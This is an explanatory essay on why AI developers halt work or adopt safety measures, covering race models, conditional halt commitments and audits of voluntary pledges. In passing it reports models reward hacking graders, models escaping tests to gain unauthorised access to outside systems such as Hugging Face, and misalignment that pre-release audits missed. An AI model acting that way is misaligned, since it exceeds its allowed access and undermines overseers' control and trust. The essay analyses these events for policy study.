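# Getting AI Developers to Halt Unsafe Work and Getting Them to Adopt Safety Measures

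## What counts as halting, and what counts as a safety measure?

AI developers, or labs, are companies that train general-purpose AI models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Frontier developers are the few, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models are among the most capable. Researchers, officials and some of the developers' own staff fear that these models could help people build weapons or break into computer networks, or could take harmful actions that nobody asked for. These fears have led to requests that developers halt or that they add safety measures. Halting means stopping, delaying, withdrawing or holding back a training run, an internal use or a release, for any length of time. Safety measures are testing, monitoring, security, misuse filters, reporting and audits that a developer adds while continuing its work.

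Public argument tends to blur halting and safety measures, partly because "pacing", a popular word in 2026, covers both. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for pacing in an essay that September. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he said he did not mean halting model training. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed a training run by at least six weeks. Finding out what a company has done means asking which stage of a model's life the decision affected and what work continued in the meantime.

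### From pretraining to everyday use

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, does this with a very large dataset. A developer can halt here by not starting a run or by stopping one partway. If it goes ahead, it can screen the data and guard the weights against theft. Amazon, for instance, promises to find and redact training data that could lead to unsafe behaviour. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes this promise in its comparison of twelve companies' frontier safety policies, the published documents in which developers set out the dangers they test for and the safeguards they will apply.

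In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training, the model attempts tasks in artificial environments, often with tools such as a code editor, and earns a reward when an automatic grader scores the result well. Sometimes it learns to fool the grader, which researchers call reward hacking. A developer can suspend all RL, a single run, or only the environments it distrusts. It can also discard recent training and return to an earlier saved copy, as Anthropic did with three days' worth in February 2026. Alternatively, it can repair the environments and keep training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a borderline case. The company froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month, during which staff flagged more than a tenth of the environments for faults such as broken tasks. The freeze counts as a safety measure because it applied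 to changes in the environments, though it surely slowed some people down.

Evaluation, the testing of a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, is a safety measure that may itself need to be halted. Testers often remove a model's cyber safeguards to see what it can do, and in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models without these safeguards had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. When it resumed them, it asked testers for an isolated environment with no internet access by default, a check of that isolation before every evaluation, and a monitor that ends the test if the model goes out of scope. Pausing evaluations also has a drawback, because a developer needs test results to decide whether to halt anything else.

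Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Staff and automated agents may use an unreleased model for months to write code and run experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the developer then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored the workloads one at a time, some only after changes. The safeguard for this stage is monitoring, which OpenAI now requires whenever anyone inside the company runs its model Astra with tools.

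Anthropic has tried halting one kind of internal use. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, although safety research may go ahead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes the rule with some scorn. The rule relates to the fear of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors, which do the same in turn.

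When a model is ready for release, a developer can delay it or limit who gets access. The safeguards that outsiders know best operate at this stage. The model refuses harmful requests, and separate programs called classifiers scan for those it fails to refuse. Much of the work behind these safeguards happens earlier. In its safety report on Astra, OpenAI credits improvements ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. After release, the developer can watch for misuse, restrict suspicious accounts, or withdraw the model.

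### Why released weights cannot come back

Withdrawing a model works only while the developer controls every copy of its weights. A request to ChatGPT or Claude goes to computers that the developer runs or rents, and the filters, monitors and account bans operate there. If the developer switches the model off, every customer loses it at once.

Some developers instead publish their weights for anyone to download. Anyone with a copy can run the model on private machines, pass it on, or train it further until it stops refusing. A developer that regrets the release can do little more than take down the download page. METR states the general rule that safeguards on a deployed model work only while the developer keeps the weights secure and in its possession. Developers who plan to publish weights therefore need to halt before publication if a halt is to be useful, and their testing has to account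 for what others will do with the model afterwards. OpenAI's policy accordingly suggests that evaluators retrain a model themselves if the company plans to release its weights.

Stealing a model has the same result as publishing it, which is why some companies treat weak security as a reason to stop training but weak misuse filters only as a reason to delay release. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, makes this distinction in its policy.

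### How much stops, for how long, and how finally

Headlines about halts mislead most about scope. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a pause in some aspects of training while smaller runs and evaluations continued, though its title suggests that the company stopped work entirely. OpenAI made several halts of different sizes that summer. It stopped certain tool-using workloads, suspended RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and held its largest planned RL run for longer. Halting all of a company's frontier training would be a much larger step.

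A halt across companies is broader still. In a unilateral halt, one developer stops while its rivals continue; in a coordinated halt, they stop together. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, asks for something close to the widest version proposed: a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a hard attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Differences of scope also explain how Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, could call stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in the same essay that announced his company's delay. He was rejecting a stop to AI development as a whole, while the delay he had ordered was a late start for one model.

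Halts can last for days, for weeks or indefinitely, but what ends them often matters more than how long they last. Anthropic's 14-day rule ends on a set date. Its pretraining delay has a minimum length, but the company will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A condition like this ties the halt to the danger more closely than a date does, but it also gives power to whoever judges whether the condition has been met. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic alone makes that judgment.

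Some halts are easy to reverse. A delayed run can start later, and an interrupted one can resume from a saved copy. A restricted release is a partial halt that the developer can relax gradually. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a plan to give the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first and to more defenders later. Withdrawal is harsher, because customers may already depend on the model. Cancellation is harsher still, at least commercially. OpenAI cancelled the launch of Astra's successor in September after the model did worse on safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Cancelling a release does not by itself stop staff from using the model internally. Only deleting the weights rules that out, and Anthropic's policy as of 2025 promised deletion as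 a last resort for a model it could not secure.

### What each request costs, and what it leaves undone

A halt delays a developer's work. A unilateral halt also reduces the developer's lead, and later spending may not restore it. Safety measures require money, computing power and staff. OpenAI says its monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. A demanding enough safety measure starts to work like a halt because it also delays other work. Anthropic's product teams paused most new features during that effort, and OpenAI acknowledges that meeting its new security standards delayed frontier research.

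Halts and safety measures also burden different people. A halt burdens investors, staff, and customers waiting for the product, including security teams that would have used it to find flaws. Safety measures burden the developer most, but they also inconvenience users. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. Bystanders bear neither burden directly, but they have a stake in both requests because an attack or an accident would harm them, and they have little say in either.

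Outsiders can partly verify that a developer has held back a release, because they can see whether the product is on sale, but a training halt is much harder to see. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for its pretraining run or will see the day it begins. The newsletter still accepts that something was delayed, because the company's stock-market prospectus disclosed a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Among safety measures, anyone can test a public model's refusals, but outsiders cannot inspect the monitoring of internal agents, and even a tester with access has to judge both whether a measure exists and whether it works. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. They could check a training schedule as easily as a monitoring system.

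A developer can undo a halt with a single decision. OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that its largest RL run was on hold and restarted it on 28 August. A developer can switch off a filter just as fast, but it has less to gain from tearing out a rebuilt network or review process, because the work of building it is already done. Safety measures are more likely to decay than to be removed deliberately. Anthropic found that, without anyone deciding to weaken the safeguard, human reviewers had dismissed some of its automated warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer than they should have been.

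A halt removes the risk from the halted activity for as long as it lasts, but it does nothing about models already in use or rivals who carry on. If nobody uses the time well, the old risk returns when work resumes. Safety measures lower the risk of work that continues, by an amount that is hard to know. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, the model refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one in twelve for other safeguards to catch. Testing can also miss serious problems. After its incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of such severe misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions.

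### Where the two requests join

Developers have linked halting to safety measures through conditional halt commitments. In these, a developer promises to stop if a model reaches a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability the developer defines in advance) without adequate safeguards in place. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls such promises "if-then commitments" and describes them as first attempts, often vague, that companies should expect to revise.

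Promises to halt are less common than promises of safeguards. In METR's December 2025 comparison, all twelve companies had committed to safeguards on deployed models. Nine had set conditions for halting a release, eight had set conditions for halting development, and only six had done both. Amazon, for example, had promised not to release a dangerous model, but METR does not list it among the companies with conditions for halting development.

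Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers across the industry agree on limits that none of them will cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*).

A halt also often ends when the developer adds safeguards. OpenAI restarted its large run once the new safety and security requirements were in place, and Anthropic resumed its evaluations under the new testing rules. A safety measure can also include a small halt. When OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

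### Why one pressure may not produce both

Pressure can get a developer to adopt a safety measure without halting anything, or to halt something without adopting a safety measure. If a large customer insists on better security, the developer can fully satisfy that customer without stopping any work, and will probably prefer to. If a public outcry makes a developer cancel a launch, the outcry may then die down while the company keeps using the model internally with no new monitoring.

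Halting and adopting safety measures also differ under gentler incentives. Amodei reports that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He is a chief executive describing his own firm's influence, so his account should be treated with some caution, but the effect is plausible for a practice that rivals can adopt without stopping work. A unilateral halt is different because a rival may gain more by continuing to work than by halting too.

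Conditional promises do not by themselves close the gap between halting work and adopting safety measures. If a company must either stop or find its safeguards adequate, commercial pressure favours finding them adequate, and the company is usually the judge. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, lets the chief executive or a delegate make the final decision on deployment and accept any remaining risk.

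Anthropic's record in 2026 shows that a developer can halt work and adopt safety measures at separate times. In February it rolled back its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. That spring it was rebuilding its training environments and moving engineers to security. In November it delayed pretraining after all, attributing the decision to a higher standard it had set for itself.

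## Why is stopping costlier for a single company than adding safeguards?

A company that stops work alone loses ground to its rivals, but adding safeguards doesn't necessarily make it fall behind.

### Two firms and one prize

Two equal firms compete for a prize worth 100, so each has a 50% chance of winning it. Each also has a 20% chance of causing an accident that costs each firm 50. If neither firm does anything about the danger, each expects a net 30, which is 50 from the prize minus 10 for its own possible accident and 10 for its rival's.

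A firm can add safeguards or halt for a while to make its work safer. Either option costs 3. Safeguards cut the firm's own accident chance to 10%, and a halt cuts it to 5%. But a firm that halts alone has only a 35% chance of winning, while its rival has 65%. If both halt, their chances stay equal. The table gives a firm's expected payoff for each choice.

| The firm's choice | Rival does nothing | Rival adds safeguards | Rival halts |
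|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 30 | 35 | 52.5 |
| Adds safeguards | 32 | 37 | 54.5 |
| Halts | 19.5 | 24.5 | 42 |

Whatever its rival does, a firm gains 2 by adding safeguards, because they reduce expected accident losses by 5 and take 3 to implement. A firm that adds them alone gets 32, and if both add them, each gets 37, so neither needs outside pressure to do so. Halting is always worth 12.5 less than adding safeguards, because it reduces accident losses by a further 2.5 but gives up 15 of the expected prize. If one firm halts while the other only adds safeguards, the first gets 24.5 and the second gets 54.5. Neither firm therefore halts, although both would prefer a joint halt, which would give each of them 42 instead of 37.

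The 15 that the halting firm gives up goes to its rival. When one firm moves from safeguards to a halt, the two firms' combined payoff rises from 74 to 79 because both face less danger. But the firm that halts is worse off, and its rival gains more than the total increase of 5.

### What would make one firm halt alone

In this example, a firm benefits from halting if the halt lowers its chance of winning by less than 2.5 points. This could be true of a firm with a long lead. If its rival cannot catch up during the halt and the firm loses only 2 points, it comes out 0.5 points ahead, even without an agreement or outside pressure. A short halt may lower a firm's chance of winning only slightly even without a long lead, which could help explain why OpenAI was able to suspend some of its training for two weeks in August 2026.

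The result would also reverse if an accident cost the firm much more. Suppose courts make a firm pay for the harm its accidents do to others. A halt cuts the firm's accident chance by 5 percentage points more than safeguards do, so it makes up for the lost 15 only if an accident costs the firm more than 300, which is three times the prize. Safeguards are worth adding once an accident costs the firm more than 30. If the cost is between 30 and 300, liability will therefore lead the firm to add safeguards but not to halt.

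Real liability may never reach the higher figure, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield warn in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies may give too little weight to catastrophes for this reason. They add that some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online information, are too diffuse to attribute to a single company.

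Uncertainty about blame weakens liability further. If the accident itself still costs the firm 50, the damages needed to make it halt must exceed 250 when a court is certain to hold it responsible, and 500 when there is only a 50% chance of that. Good records and independent investigations can therefore strengthen a firm's incentive to halt as much as larger penalties can.

### When safety costs speed

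Safeguards in the worked example are cheap and do not slow the firm down. Many race models assume the opposite. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so caution always slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another.

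Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety slightly improves its chance of winning, but also makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), capped at 1 (full safety), where e is the enmity between teams. If μ is 1 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. If the enmity between two teams falls by half, both choose full safety.

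More information about capability can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster when nobody knows any team's capability, a 33% risk when each team knows only its own, and a 42% risk when all capabilities are public. When they are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by e, so a team that is barely ahead takes almost no care. At low enmity, and where capability counts for little, public information can be safer than private information, but complete ignorance is never riskier than either.

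No team in this model can halt, but each must give up speed for any safety it adds. The model's precautions are therefore more like the halt in the worked example than the safeguards in that example, so the results are a poor guide to measures that cost money but take little time.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies which strategies spread when firms copy whoever is doing well. A firm can always play safe, always play unsafe, or start safe and then copy its rival's last move. Unsafe firms avoid the cost of precautions and move s times as fast as safe ones, but they run a risk, p, of a setback that wipes out their earnings.

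In a short race, where the final prize dwarfs earnings along the way, firms as a group do better by playing safe if p is above 1 − 1/s, but safe habits spread only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 comes from adding up each type of firm's share of the prize against both types of rival. A safe firm gets half the prize against another safe firm and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of one half. An unsafe firm gets the whole prize against a safe firm and half against another unsafe one, for a total of one and a half, which is three times as much. If unsafe firms move 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), the thresholds are 33% and 78%. When p is between those figures, firms drift into unsafe play even though all of them would be better off safe.

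Han and colleagues conclude that below 33%, regulation would do harm by suppressing risks worth taking. That conclusion depends on their measure of welfare, which is the average payoff to the firms in the race. Counting harm to bystanders would make more regulation worthwhile.

The model also includes a chance that an unsafe firm gets caught and loses its earnings for that round. This can deter firms in a long race, where the earnings from each round matter most. In a short race, even certain detection has little effect because the penalty doesn't reduce the prize, and the chance of being caught appears in neither threshold.

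A sequel, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), models firms that choose whether to sign a binding agreement to act safely, with penalties only for signatories who break it. This arrangement led to socially beneficial outcomes in every short-race scenario in the paper. The result supports pledges backed by sanctions, which most voluntary promises lack.

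### When firms choose speed and safety separately

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats speed and safety separately. It considers three labs racing from the point when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Reaching the end sooner improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

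In Gan's starting case, each lab spends half its computing power on capability research, finishes in 18 months and faces a 75% risk of catastrophe. The last two figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If a common rule set the pace that was best for the labs jointly, they would take 69 months to finish and the risk would fall to 6%.

A racing lab will accept a month of delay only if it removes much more danger than the common rule would require. On Gan's measure of accumulated hazard, the required reduction is 0.25% under the common rule, which covers the cost of receiving money later, and 8.3% for a racing lab. About 0.5 points of the increase arise because the lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The remaining 7.5 points or so arise because delay hurts its odds of winning the prize, a loss matched by its rivals' gain, as in the worked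 example.

A lone halt still reduces the risk of catastrophe in this model. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. This drop is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound every lab.

However, safety measures can lead labs to go faster, which offsets part of the benefit. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs raise their capability research from 50% to 75%. Risk still falls, to 54%, but it would be 4% if the labs also followed a common rule on speed. Getting companies to adopt safety measures could therefore make them less willing to halt, because racing becomes safer and more attractive.

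These figures illustrate how the incentives work and are not forecasts. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore cannot prove that the prize drives real companies. The hurdle for a month of delay falls from 8.3% to 1.7% if racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%.

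Companies also put more of their resources into capability research when they have more competitors. In the main version of Gan's model, two labs would devote 11% of their computing power to it, three would devote 50%, and four would devote 95%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that adding firms to an industry shifts its resources from safety to speed. In their model, once the market is large enough, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, even though they expect that achieving it will leave them worse off.

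### Would each company stop if the others did?

The usual name for this situation is a prisoner's dilemma, which Axios uses in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both cooperated. The choice between halting and adding safeguards in the worked example fits this description. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the label.

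The main alternative to a prisoner's dilemma is an assurance game, in which each player would stop if it were confident that the other would too. Some company leaders talk as though they are in an assurance game, but what they say also fits a prisoner's dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" to the question of whether he would call for a pause, provided that all his competitors were certain to join it. Amodei agreed, though he added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Both players in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer to stop together. The difference is that in an assurance game, a company would stay stopped once its rivals had stopped.

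The worked example becomes an assurance game if each firm can see when the other is working and can resume quickly. Suppose a firm that breaks a joint halt gains only 2 points of winning chance before its rival notices and restarts. Both firms then work with safeguards, and the firm that broke the halt gets 39 while its rival gets 35. It would have gotten 42 by keeping to the halt, so breaking it is a mistake. But a firm that expects its rival to carry on should also carry on, because it would get 37 by doing so and 35 by halting first.

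The firm's decision now depends on how much it trusts its rival. Askell and colleagues suggest weighing each outcome by the probability that the other firm will cooperate. Here, a firm should halt if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to halt too. Each extra point of head start gained by cheating raises that threshold by 20 percentage points, and if the head start exceeds 5 points, no level of trust is enough. In the original example, even complete trust would not make halting worthwhile.

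In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show that the level of danger also affects which game the firms are playing. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research advances at a constant rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster can occur only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own progress and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

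If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. In this range both earn more by racing together than by slowing down together, so they face no dilemma, although their racing may be a serious problem for the public. If the danger is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the two limits, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. Faster safety research lowers both limits, which makes restraint easier to sustain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies a related analysis to countries.

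Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm learns about its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, then at moderate levels of danger the firms can keep to a safe pace only if the release comes soon after the progress. This condition is hard to meet because firms can use a model internally for months before releasing it.

In *Racing to Ruin*, where a stop is permanent, each firm also worries that its rival may be the kind that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that when trust is low, the firms always race until disaster. When trust is moderate, they may stop at once or race to disaster. When it is high, an endless race between two rational firms is very unlikely. At moderate trust, transparency that makes detection slightly faster can destroy the outcome in which both firms stop early, because each is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. Much faster detection restores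 that outcome.

These findings are compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' earlier warning about information. In their model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single decision about safety. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms can still respond after learning whether a rival has stopped. Publishing test scores could therefore intensify a race, while letting rivals confirm a halt could help end it.

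Companies face an assurance game only if they expect the danger to hurt their own profits and can see whether rivals have halted. Rivals mostly can't see training halts. Until companies have some way to assure one another, they are probably closer to a prisoner's dilemma than Hassabis's and Amodei's answers suggest.

### Is the race partly a belief?

A sceptic could object that companies help create the pressure they complain about. An executive who keeps saying that rivals will never stop has an excuse to carry on and gives those rivals a reason to do the same. Even the employees' petition for a slowdown, which Axios describes, says that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one lab from stopping.

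This objection has some support. Askell and colleagues note that being first is not always an advantage, since later companies can learn from the leader's research and from the market's response. They also suggest that companies may believe their interests conflict more than they do. They assume that companies are profit-seeking as a kind of worst case, which they do not find plausible, and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. *Against racing to AGI*, which is mostly about states, goes further, arguing that racing is in nobody's self-interest.

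Actual behaviour may also vary more than the models imply. *To regulate or not* has inspired games in which unsafe development wins every round and any loss comes only at the end. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that people vary more in how they play such a game than frontier language models do.

A company that doubts its rivals will stop has reason to continue even if it is wrong about them, and changing its own mind would not remove its rivals' doubts. Credible information about rivals' intentions could be enough to produce a halt in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company does better by continuing whatever its rival intends.

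Companies may also be wrong about how much a halt would lower their chance of winning. If a firm in the worked example thinks the drop will be 15 percentage points when the true figure is 2, correcting the mistake is enough to make it halt alone. Gan's results are similarly sensitive to how much arriving early matters to winning the prize. If it matters half as much, racing labs cut their capability research from 50% to 8% of their computing power. None of these models measures how far a real company falls behind by halting.

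## Do companies keep voluntary promises to adopt safety measures?

If safeguards cost as little as the worked example assumes, companies should keep promises to adopt them even when nobody can punish a lapse. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on promises the White House obtained in 2023. By the end of 2024, the companies could show they had done about half of what they had promised.

### The White House promises of 2023

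Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House set up no way to monitor them. They were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to the staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

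The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%), while Apple scored lowest (13%). Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
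| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Attack models to find their flaws (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Secure model weights | 17% |

The labelling commitment's top score overstates what companies did. Half of them made no audio or image models, so most of that half met the commitment without doing anything. The companies that did make such models averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

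The paper gives two different weight security scores for Palantir, a data-analysis company. The text lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, which gives the 17% average. The results table gives it full marks, which would leave ten companies at zero and raise the average to 23%, though weight security would still rank last.

None of the eight commitments requires a company to halt anything. The closest is a promise to report on the adversarial testing that helped determine whether a model was fit to deploy. This implies that a company will decide whether a model is fit, but it doesn't specify what result should stop a release. A company could have scored 100% without ever delaying a model, so the study is evidence only about adopting safety measures.

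### What a score for disclosure can show

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have no such practice, or it may have one that it hasn't disclosed. Companies have the strongest reason to withhold details about how they secure model weights, because those details could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so Wang and colleagues argue that the others could probably disclose more without weakening their security.

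A positive score is also limited evidence, because it means only that a company published a sufficient account of what it does. Nobody inspected the practice itself. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

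The researchers were stricter about some of the companies' own claims. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but got no point because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta said it had fulfilled its promise to share information by publishing material about its models. The researchers counted that as public reporting instead, because the promise was about sharing information with other companies and governments beyond what is published.

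Vague wording made it harder to judge whether companies kept their promises. In the commitment on societal risks, companies promised to "protect children" and "advance privacy" without specifying how much would be enough. The first version of the commitments also covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so on a literal reading, a company that stayed behind the frontier might have had no obligations. The September version changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

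### Did signing change what companies did?

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September.

These are nearly the same finding, because six of the seven July signatories belong to the forum. The exception, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the September group. Its score doesn't suggest that signing early helped a company outside the forum, though one company is very little evidence.

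Membership could improve a company's practices, since the forum publishes technical guidance on meeting voluntary commitments. It also raised scores directly, because seven companies got credit for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, largely through their forum membership. But that was only one of 30 indicators and accounts for about 3 points of the 33-point gap. Much of the rest is probably because the members are large AI developers with safety staff and reputations to protect, and would have done much of this work anyway. Wang and colleagues similarly suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the July group's businesses.

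The study cannot show that the promises caused the practices, because it has no scores from before July 2023 or from similar companies that never signed. Companies also have a commercial reason to adopt some of the practices. All 16 companies report what their models can do, which is useful advertising, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got credit for reporting safety evaluations.

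The journalist Melissa Heikkilä did an earlier check for MIT Technology Review, a year after the first seven companies signed in July, using answers from six of them. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, public reporting or rewards for outsiders who report flaws. The two assessments used different evidence and largely agree.

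### Who published a safety policy after Seoul?

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed an agreement that included a promise to publish frontier safety policies and a clause on halting. Four more joined later. The promise to publish is easier to check than most of the White House promises, because anyone can see whether a company has published a policy.

By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with policies, including ten of the original 16 signatories as well as Magic and Nvidia. The six original signatories missing from its list were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. So more than a third of the original group had not published a policy, even though this required little more than writing a plan and making it public.

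Some companies had published safety policies before the Seoul summit, the first in September 2023, eight months earlier. The promise made at the summit may have spread the practice to companies such as Naver and G42, but it did not cause those earlier policies.

The published policies also differ in how much they require of companies. Cohere's concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, and METR does not list it among the nine policies with capability thresholds. Only seven of the twelve policies include an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. A company whose policy lacks this can test a model half-heartedly, find nothing alarming and still comply.

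Eleven of the twelve policies include a promise to secure model weights. Cohere, Meta and Nvidia all made this promise, and all three scored zero on weight security in the White House study. They may have improved their security during 2025, but their policies show only that they promised to secure the weights.

California now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so policies published since the requirement began are weaker evidence of what companies do voluntarily.

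### When an outsider can read the private version

A company can keep a promise of transparency by publishing a risk report, but readers still have to decide whether to believe the report. Anthropic has let METR check some of its reports against internal information, and the results suggest that readers should be cautious.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic published another report in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk had been low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

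The August report also had a private version, which was less reassuring. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below a twofold speedup, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible but thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was therefore defensible, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

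A study of public documents like Wang and colleagues' could not have caught this. It would have given Anthropic credit for reporting.

### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Like the 2023 commitments, it adds safety measures but does not require a halt.

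Wang and colleagues objected that, in the earlier promises, the White House had asked much the same of 16 very different companies and had left the public no way to verify what they did. The accord addresses the first objection by having only six signatories, and an auditor could address the second by verifying what they do. How much the auditor contributes will depend on who chooses it, what it may see and whether it may publish what it finds.

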